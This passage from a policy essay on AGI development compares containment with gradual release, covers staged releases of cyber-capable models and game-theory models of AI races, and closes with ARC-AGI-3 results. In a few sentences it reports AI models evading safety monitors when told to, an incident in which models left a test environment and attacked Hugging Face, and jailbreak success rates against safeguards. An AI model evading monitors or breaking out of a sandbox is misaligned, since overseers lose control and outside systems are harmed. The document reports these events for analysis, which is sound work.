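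The containment strategy therefore depends on stopping at about the second generation and using the time to learn how to make later systems safe. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would teach developers enough. They expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in advanced systems, where people could not recover from a failure. If so, a system weak enough to contain would not show the faults that matter most. Supporters have to hope that early AGI is similar enough to its successors for the lessons to carry over, and that developers will recognise the last generation their container can hold.

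## The view that gradual release teaches more than isolation

Even if containment works, developers may not learn enough from it about the more capable systems that come next. People who favour gradual release add that developers don't learn enough about the isolated system itself, because a model's behaviour depends partly on who uses it and what they want from it. They would release each model while the harm from its mistakes is still tolerable and apply the lessons to its successor. OpenAI, the best-known advocate of this approach, calls it iterative deployment.

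### The case for small steps

OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* observes that most expert forecasts about AI have been wrong, which makes it hard to plan without evidence from real use. OpenAI hopes that releasing weaker systems first will avoid situations in which developers have only "one shot to get it right".

The public also finds rare faults faster than a test team can. Suppose Alder, the invented model from earlier, gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who hold 5,000 ordinary conversations with it have about a 5% chance of seeing this happen. If the public holds a million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times on the first day. Testers can narrow the gap by deliberately trying to provoke faults, but only where they think to look. But with public release, about ten people get the dangerous advice that day, so this way of learning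 is acceptable only for faults that do limited harm.

OpenAI's second argument is that people, governments and institutions need time to understand a new technology, adapt the economy to it and write rules for it, and that they can do this more safely while the stakes are low. For example, a school that has already dealt with essays by a mediocre chatbot is better prepared for essays by a good one.

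A company that works in secret for years may confront the public with one large jump. Suppose Alder's company trains a new generation every six months. If it releases each one, the public adjusts to one generation's progress at a time. If it releases nothing for two years and then releases the latest, the public gets four generations' progress in a day. Isolation causes this jump only when the company skips releases, which it would do if its models kept failing their reviews or if it preferred to keep them for itself. A company that holds every generation back for three months of tests still releases one generation at a time, only three months later.

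### Whether the lessons carry over

All of this assumes that weak systems resemble strong ones. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap, so the only way to prepare was to practise on weak systems as if they were dangerous. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning from each how to make the next one safe. If that is right, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI recalls that people who expected a leap thought releasing ChatGPT was bad for safety, while people who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

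Progress that is steady on average can still bring surprises. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models and other training methods are useful but not definitive. A company could learn from millions of customers how people misuse a chatbot and still know very little about how an agent behaves when it works alone for a week.

In 2026, limited use inside OpenAI revealed misbehaviour in its model for long tasks that years of public releases had not prepared the company for. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained this one to remember them better. Improving the model's results on tests based on the real failures also made it behave more safely in later use. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the company's new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the rest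 to be minor. OpenAI counts the episode as support for iterative deployment. The episode is good evidence that developers learn from using models for real work, but it is much weaker evidence for giving the public early access, because the use was internal.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Over the following months it published progressively larger versions, as MindStudio's *What Is Iterative Deployment?* recounts. Anyone could download them, so the stages limited the public model's capability rather than who could have it. The largest version came out that November, and OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

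It is hard to draw a conclusion from GPT-2's delayed release. The model may never have been dangerous, the delay may have helped, or people may have misused it without anyone noticing. By 2025 OpenAI was describing its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. According to The Decoder, he considers the GPT-2 release an early case of iterative deployment. His complaint has some merit, because a precaution can be reasonable even if it proves unnecessary.

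### Claude Mythos Preview, for defenders first

Seven years later, Anthropic based its release stages on who the users were. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had no plans to make the model generally available. It gave access for defensive work to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

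Anthropic reasoned that other developers would soon have similar models, and that some might be less careful. It wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before then, and planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model in the meantime. Simon Willison, a software developer, published a blog post that day titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

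Within seven weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Repairing flaws was now harder than finding them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, many of whom are volunteers. They had patched only 75, or about 14%, partly because many reports were recent, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic could have found these flaws with the model in isolation, but it could not have learned how quickly other people would fix them.

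Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the next stage, which in June added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said at the time that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

Anthropic later developed a second line of models, called Claude Fable, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Mythos is for vetted security teams and life scientists, while Fable offers most of the same abilities to many more people. This wider access spreads the model's benefits but makes everyone's safety depend on the safeguards. In April, an outsider who knew how to defeat the safeguards would still have had no access to the model.

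### GPT-6 Astra, with its strongest cyber functions held back

OpenAI combined a broad release with a restricted one. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help.
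- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

The release began two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak security programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got the strongest cyber functions at first. OpenAI planned to extend these to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes Blue as the tier for general-purpose models adapted to defensive work. A second tier, Daybreak Red, offers models trained specifically to find flaws and test attacks.

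OpenAI justified the broad release by pointing to its safeguards. In tests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers to detect misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts that seem risky.

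The release also gives OpenAI far more behaviour to study. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that automated monitors check the model for misbehaviour whenever outside users let it work with tools. But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. The extra data will help less if the model's reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

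In November, OpenAI introduced the more specialised GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that part of the model's training simulated a July incident in which OpenAI's models left a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The simulation was meant to teach the model to follow customers' instructions about which systems it could access. OpenAI drew this lesson from a failed test rather than from a release.

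Learning from users also requires their data, which they may not want to share. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. OpenAI later told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

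OpenAI's practice in 2026 is more cautious than its 2023 essay, which discussed open-sourcing models as one way to promote wider use. But OpenAI also wrote in the essay that it would change its plans significantly if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits, and the 2025 statement anticipated limiting some models to trusted users. OpenAI has since called for an organisation through which the world could slow frontier development when necessary, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It still releases most of a new model's abilities to the public, but vetted users now get the most dangerous ones first.

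### Defenders who have to wait

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences before AI-enabled attacks became far more common. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that the companies urged governments to speed up trusted-access programmes, especially for critical infrastructure suppliers, and to give other defenders broader access to defensive tools. They also asked AI developers for "responsible model access" and significant funding, but named no sums, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). OpenAI is now offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*.

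Supporters of gradual release argue that restricting a model doesn't stop attackers from getting a similar one elsewhere. A hospital without access to the best model may soon face attackers whose model is nearly as good. Access has already helped some defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how CERT Polska, a Polish cyber-response team, used OpenAI models to help identify six flaws in MikroTik router software. The team confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. This is OpenAI's own account, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company considers sales to defenders a critical source of revenue.

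Supporters of restricted release can agree with nearly all of this, because the signatories asked for trusted access rather than access for everyone. The practical question is how many people a company can trust. In the month when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, OpenAI was expanding its own programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. Only the highest tier got OpenAI's specialised cyber model.

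Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools. Suppose each approved user has a 0.1% chance of misusing the model or losing control of an account. With 200 users, the chance of at least one such incident is about 18%. With 200,000, about 200 incidents should be expected. At that scale vetting alone is not enough, and the company also needs to monitor users and limit what each can do. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report by Duan, Kara and colleagues (2026), treats access control as one of five safeguards, together with filtering the training data, further training, monitoring and tests before deployment.

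Wider access may also help less than expected if repairs remain the bottleneck. A maintainer with 100 unrepaired flaws gains little from a tool that finds another 100, unless it also writes the patches. Many of Anthropic's partners now also use the model to write patches.

### Who decides

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* that the first companies Anthropic chose to receive Mythos Preview were all American. The Bank of England pressed Anthropic to give British banks access, while regulators and executives elsewhere, particularly in Europe, said they did not yet have it. Yoshua Bengio told Nolan it made no sense that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else".

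Bengio favors public oversight over general release. He wants a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee such decisions, though it would have to avoid capture by the companies it regulates. He also wants international commitments that include China. In the same interview he warned that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Releasing a dangerous model to everyone would end its maker's control over access, but it would also give the model's abilities to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

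The companies have responded by admitting more users. Anthropic's June expansion was international, and OpenAI has given cyber models to NATO, the EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. These users still depend on the company and its government. In 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government approved. A foreign bank that relied on these models would have lost access because of the US government's decision.

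Strict isolation causes less of this problem than selective access does. A company gets little advantage from a model while it is air-gapped for testing, but gains one when it starts using the model for its own research and products while outsiders wait. A rule about public release wouldn't prevent that, so anyone worried about concentrated power also needs to know how companies use their models internally.

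### A head start of months

Restricting a model delays the spread of its capabilities for only a limited time. Bengio estimated in April 2026 that the leading Chinese models were about six months behind the American ones, and Chinese developers are progressing rapidly with open-weight models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

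The value of a short head start depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a company's software has 600 flaws that the new model can find, and the company repairs 50 a month. With a six-month head start, it will have repaired half of them by the time attackers get a similar model. If it worked twice as fast, it could repair them all. It also has to persuade its customers to install the updates, and newer models may find flaws that earlier ones missed. OpenAI says GPT-6 has found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla had already searched with Mythos Preview.

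Restricting a model can give defenders months to make repairs before somebody else releases a similar one. Critics of restriction sometimes conclude that a company might as well release its model now, since a similar one will come soon, but this would give up those months. If every leading developer reasoned this way, defenders would have no such interval. Restriction may even lengthen the interval, because competitors can't train their own models on the answers of a model they can't use.

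A company can also correct too much caution more easily than too little, since it can release the model later. If it offers the model through its own servers, it can still block a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that other people hold. OpenAI's 2025 statement advises developers who are thinking of sharing weights to consider how a malicious user could modify the model, including by further training. This loss of control is a strong reason to offer a model through a service first. It doesn't count against open weights for models whose worst uses are tolerable, and Bengio himself sees benefits for transparency and democracy in open systems.

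### When outsiders should first meet the system

Gradual release and staged containment both proceed in steps, and both require developers to stop or go back when something goes wrong. They differ mainly on when outsiders should first use the system. Under staged containment, the public gets access to a model only after it has passed reviews in isolation. Supporters of gradual release want outsiders involved sooner because they consider outside use an essential part of the test.

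The better order depends on which fault developers are looking for. If Alder tends to give tedious answers or misunderstand accountants, its developers will learn this fastest from customers, and the mistakes will do little harm. If it might attack other companies' computers, the developers need to find out before it can connect to them. Developers don't know in advance which faults a new model has, so they have good reason to test for the most harmful ones in isolation first. Those tests can't show how the model will behave in every real situation, so a small release would still be useful afterwards.

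Defenders could also benefit while a model is still isolated. OpenAI's 2025 statement suggests that a company might release tools or technologies that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. For example, the developers could copy open-source programs into an isolated cluster, have the model search them for security flaws, and send the maintainers only the findings that people had checked. Banks and hospitals might be reluctant to hand over their private code, and somebody would still have to check every report. This approach would work best for public software, where defenders could start repairs before any outsider had access to the model.

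## Why competition may lead companies to skip safeguards

Testing a model in isolation takes time, and a company that does it may lose customers to one that doesn't. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition can push AI companies to take less care than they themselves would like. This can happen even if nobody at the company is reckless, because the company pays for the whole safeguard and gets only part of the benefit.

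Suppose Alder's developer can spend $50 million on a stronger container, which would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would do $20 billion of damage, but only $2 billion of that would fall on the company. On average, the container would prevent $200 million of damage, four times its cost, but would save the company only $20 million. A company that cared only about profit would therefore not build it.

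Competition raises the company's cost of building the container. If the work delays Alder by a month and a rival takes $100 million of sales in that time, the cost triples to $150 million. Most of the extra cost is not a loss to society, because the sales go to the rival.

### What a leading company stands to gain

Askell and colleagues list several advantages of arriving first. A company can patent its inventions or keep them secret, its customers may find it troublesome to switch, and it gets first pick of scarce chips, data and researchers. Coming second has advantages too, such as being able to copy the leader's research and see what customers want. Askell and colleagues therefore assume, rather than claim to show, that the leader has at least a moderate advantage.

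The sums involved are large. In October 2026 Anthropic published its IPO prospectus, which showed its finances in full for the first time (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). The figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | Annual accounts, which US rules require an auditor to check |
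| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | Annual accounts, as above |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | Annual accounts, as above |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million | Half-year accounts, normally unaudited |

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge. The charge arose because the company's valuation had risen, which made the notes that investors can convert into shares more valuable. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

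The company's revenue in that half-year averaged about $2.7 billion a month. Delaying one new model would cost much less than that, because the company would keep selling its older ones. But if the delay sent even a twentieth of its revenue to rivals, the company would lose roughly $135 million a month.

Investors are betting on much larger sums. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), some current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. Reuters got that estimate from unnamed investors, and its fall of a quarter in one week shows how uncertain it is. Meanwhile, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

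None of this measures the reward for being first. Anthropic launched its chatbot after ChatGPT and still grew this fast, so a follower can catch up. A leader can also quickly lose its position, which gives it a reason to hurry with every new model. Askell and colleagues call this a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of one another rather than reach a finishing line.

### Racing to the precipice

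Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of a race that does have a finishing line. It works as follows:

- Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
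- A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

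Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The result is easiest to derive for two teams, Maple and Rowan, that know each other's capability. Maple leads by Δ. If Maple chooses safety level s, Rowan can win only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth almost s − Δ to Rowan. Standing aside is worth s × (1 − e), the chance that Maple succeeds multiplied by the value Rowan puts on a rival's success, where e is the enmity between the teams. Rowan stands aside if s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e. Maple therefore sets its safety level at Δ ÷ e, or at 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

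If enmity is 0.5 and Maple has a small lead of 0.1, Maple's safety level is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Maple can't simply decide to be more careful, because if it raised its safety level to 0.5, Rowan could win with a level just under 0.4. Rowan would overtake Maple, since doing so would be worth almost 0.4 to Rowan, compared with 0.25 for standing aside.

With a lead of 0.4, Maple's safety level is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, Maple takes every precaution. Maple's values are the same in each case, so the change in safety comes only from the size of its lead.

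Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk over all possible capabilities. With μ set to 1, they produce these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

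Adding teams raises the risk in every column. When no team knows its capability, each of n teams has a one-in-n chance of winning. Precautions always reduce a team's chance of winning but benefit it only if it wins, so they become less worthwhile as n grows. When every team knows all the capabilities, the risk rises because the runner-up is more likely to be close behind the leader when there are more teams.

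As an exception, adding teams lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% for two teams to 4.0% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this situation, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

Enmity between teams raises the risk because a team has a reason to cut precautions only if it minds a rival succeeding first. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

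Surprisingly, the race can be more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut precautions, while a team without this knowledge has neither reason. But at an enmity of 0.5, the race is safer when teams know every team's capability than when each knows only its own.

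These percentages depend on the strong assumptions that each team decides only once, that precautions always slow it down, and that no court or customer punishes carelessness. But the model also leaves out harm to everyone else. The teams take unsafe risks even though they expect a disaster to hurt them, so the uneven sharing of harm in the Alder example would make matters worse.

### When a safety rule could do harm

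A later model, from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), leads to different advice. It simulates a race over many rounds in which teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most. An unsafe team works v times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. If the final prize is close and far larger than the income along the way, the outcome depends on two thresholds.

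If all the teams skip safeguards, they reach the prize v times as fast, but each keeps its winnings with a probability of only 1 − p. The teams are therefore better off all being safe when v × (1 − p) is less than 1, or equivalently when p is greater than 1 − 1/v.

Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when p, the risk an unsafe team takes, is greater than 1 − 1/(3v), where v reflects its speed advantage. Suppose a team is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, so it averages a quarter of the prize. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, so it averages three quarters, which is then multiplied by v for speed and by 1 − p for the risk.

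If unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%:

- Above 78%, the danger is so great that teams are careful without being told. Han and colleagues call this the compliance zone.
- Between 33% and 78%, the teams would all be better off if they were careful, but each is tempted not to be. A safety rule helps in this dilemma zone.
- Below 33%, the teams gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks. In this innovation zone, a rule that slows them down would leave them worse off.

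If the final prize is far away, careful teams usually prevail, because steady income matters more than finishing first. There is still a dilemma zone, but the teams in it are too cautious, and in the model they would do better if risk-taking were encouraged. Adding teams enlarges the dilemma zone whether the prize is near or far.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a general reason to make the race less fierce, but Han and colleagues want policymakers to first find out which zone the race is in. That is hard to do with a new kind of AI model because nobody knows how likely it is to cause a disaster.

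Han and colleagues also measure welfare by the teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public. With a 20% chance of a setback and the same speed advantage of 1.5, an unsafe race earns the teams 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as much as a safe one, which puts it in the innovation zone. But if each setback also caused outsiders losses greater than a team's whole return from a safe race, those losses would on average outweigh the teams' gain. A rule could therefore be worthwhile at much lower risks than in their model.

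### Whether a shared disaster would slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that companies may not slow down even if an accident could ruin all of them, because in its model the shared loss cancels out of each competitor's decision. A company that expects its rival to continue faces the risk of disaster whether or not it joins in, so waiting would give up the prize without making it any safer.

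The physicist Max Tegmark applies similar reasoning to the United States and China in *The Hopium Wars*. He calls their contest a "suicide race" because both lose if either builds an AGI that nobody can control. He says the people who want to race accept that AI could take over, but expect to keep control of their own. If he is right, only competitors who doubt their own safeguards will hold back for fear of a shared disaster.

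Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. In their model, two profit-seeking companies can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading company gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the companies can settle into keeping pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

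The two cutoffs depend on how fast safety research advances and how much each company's progress affects both companies' profits. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the cutoffs are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes restraint easier to sustain, and it also reduces the danger directly. Restraint is possible only because a company that slows down can expect its rival to respond, since it would gain nothing by slowing down if the rival pressed on regardless.

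In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals can increase the danger, because teams choose only once and can use what they know only to compete. Companies that meet repeatedly can also use it to check that a rival is keeping its side of a bargain, which reverses the result. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have built until they deploy it, because a longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival notices. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so checks on a bargain would have to cover internal deployment.

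Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of harm being shared unevenly. In this model, three companies are developing AI that automates more and more of its own research. If they race, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule sets the pace for all three, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is 6%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario and doesn't offer it as an estimate.

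If finishing early no longer helped a company win the prize, the risk would fall to 12%, even though each company still ignored the danger it created for the others. If the companies took full account of that danger but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%. Competition for the prize therefore seems to matter more than ignoring the danger to others, but this partly reflects Gan's assumption about the strength of the contest, which was set so that the companies would race at a chosen speed. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public.

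Gan also finds that when one company slows down alone, its rivals only partly match it, so its restraint achieves much less than a common rule would. In the same analysis, when a rule makes every company do more safety research, the companies use some of the added safety to go faster. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, which is still far above the 6% under a common pace.

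Some evidence comes from people as well as mathematical models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. These results fit both the fear that companies will race each other and the hope that they will hold back if their rivals do. But unlike companies, the participants did not have to answer to courts, customers or employees.

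### What makes caution pay

Drug companies also benefit from speed, but they don't generally compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that law and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They use a simple game between two companies to show how such pressures work. The numbers here are invented, and each is the first company's payoff.

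| | Rival is careful | Rival skips safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company skips safeguards | 12 | 3 |

Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by skipping safeguards. But if both skip them, each gets 3 instead of the 10 it would get if both were careful. Suppose skipping safeguards leads to fines or lost sales worth 2.5. The payoff for skipping then falls to 9.5 if the rival is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. The company now does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. A moderate penalty can therefore be enough if the companies trust each other to be careful. A penalty of more than 3 would make caution the better choice even without that trust.

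Such penalties can come from several directions, and each works only under certain conditions.

Liability for damages encourages caution if a court can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay. Anthropic's total assets in June were $147 billion, so it could not have compensated the victims of a trillion-dollar accident. Its shareholders have a strong incentive to prevent accidents because they could lose everything they had invested, but that incentive is no stronger for a ten-trillion-dollar accident than for a two-trillion-dollar one. Askell and colleagues also point out that some victims, such as future generations, can't sue.

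Buyers reward safety if they can judge it and if they would suffer from an accident themselves. Few people can assess a complicated model, but large businesses can ask for test results and write safety terms into contracts. Their influence is growing. More than half of the Fortune 500 companies each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to Khaleej Times. But these businesses have less reason to care about accidents that hurt only other people. A bank, for example, gains little when its AI supplier prevents a test model from attacking a stranger's computers.

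An insurer could charge a company less for having better containers, saving it money every year rather than only after an accident. To set the price, the insurer has to estimate how likely an accident is and how much it would cost, which is difficult for a model unlike any before it. Askell and colleagues warn that the largest losses might be too great for any insurer to cover. Governments could require insurance, but companies would still need to find an insurer willing to sell it.

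Employees often care about what their work does to other people, and a company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers has to listen to them. But employees can act on this concern only if they know about the danger and can afford to object. Tegmark notes that some whistleblowers have put their stock options at risk by speaking out. As a company's valuation rises, employees who own its shares have more money to lose if they object.

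A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years has a reason to protect its reputation by avoiding scandals. This incentive is weaker if the public never hears about an accident or blames the whole industry for it. But if the public blames the whole industry, careful companies have a reason to police careless ones.

Companies can cooperate on safety through an industry body, but Askell and colleagues' examples suggest that the body needs outside support. The American nuclear industry's inspection organisation has a better record than the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear organisation works with a government regulator, which can punish companies that ignore the inspectors.

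Most of these pressures build up as accidents lead to lawsuits, higher premiums and lost customers. Askell and colleagues think that liability and markets may do little if progress comes in a sudden jump, because the decisive system could arrive before any company had faced these consequences. Rules that apply before a company trains or tests a model would then matter more.

### The charge that companies exaggerate the danger

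Some critics argue instead that leading developers exaggerate the dangers of AI to obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Economists call this regulatory capture. Yann LeCun has long been one of these critics, and Fudenberg and Koh cite others who warned in 2026 that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

The charge is plausible because many safety rules cost a small company about as much as a large one. Suppose every developer had to pay $20 million a year for outside audits. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic would bring in that much revenue in about five hours. In 2023, the audits would have cost almost half of its $41 million annual revenue. A large company can therefore support a rule that might have stopped it from growing when it was small.

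Constantin's *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026) reports that LeCun said in an October 2026 interview that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". But he also called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded" and described some safety-minded staff as paranoid. This implies that they are sincerely mistaken, not that they are inventing a danger to keep out competitors. LeCun has a commercial interest of his own, since his company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative kind of AI.

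Tegmark replies that some of the warnings come from people who don't profit from them. Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have no AI company to promote, and whistleblowers stand to lose money. He also says the companies' investors have no such conflict of interest, but this is less convincing because investors gain when others believe that a technology is powerful. Anthropic's prospectus mentions the risks of AI too, but that is weak evidence for either side because a company that sells shares has a legal reason to disclose whatever might go wrong.

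A warning can be true even when the person giving it stands to profit, as when a locksmith warns about burglary. The motives of AI companies are a good reason to want independent evidence of the danger and to look closely at who would pay for a proposed rule, but they don't show that the danger is small. A company could also exaggerate the danger in public and still skip safeguards in private, so evidence that it does one doesn't rule out the other.

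Lawmakers can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by applying the strictest rules only to developers of frontier models. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this choice. In the model, when every team knows how far along the others are, the winner's precautions depend only on its lead over the second-place team. Driving out a start-up that is years behind would not change that lead, so the market would lose a competitor without the race becoming safer.

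## Evidence on how general current systems are

No one can tell from a single test how far off AGI is. Testers can measure how well a model solves puzzles it has never seen, how long a task it can finish, or whether a client would accept its work, and a model may do very well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzle test, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. In one, the player moves through a maze with guards and roaming patrols. Players have to learn the controls, guess the goal and plan how to reach it, all through trial and error. People can solve every game.

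The score depends on how many actions a player takes to complete a level, compared with the median for people who completed it. A model that tries every move until something works therefore scores poorly even if it completes the level. ARC Prize got the medians by testing about 500 members of the public.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. The researchers behind *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) knew of no other test of general agentic intelligence that AI had not already mastered. GPT-6 Astra took the test in September with two different harnesses, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of scores:

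| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to keep Astra's earlier reasoning from one request to the next and condense the record when it gets long. Astra at its lowest setting did far better with the Provider Adapter than Astra at its highest setting did with the Standard harness.

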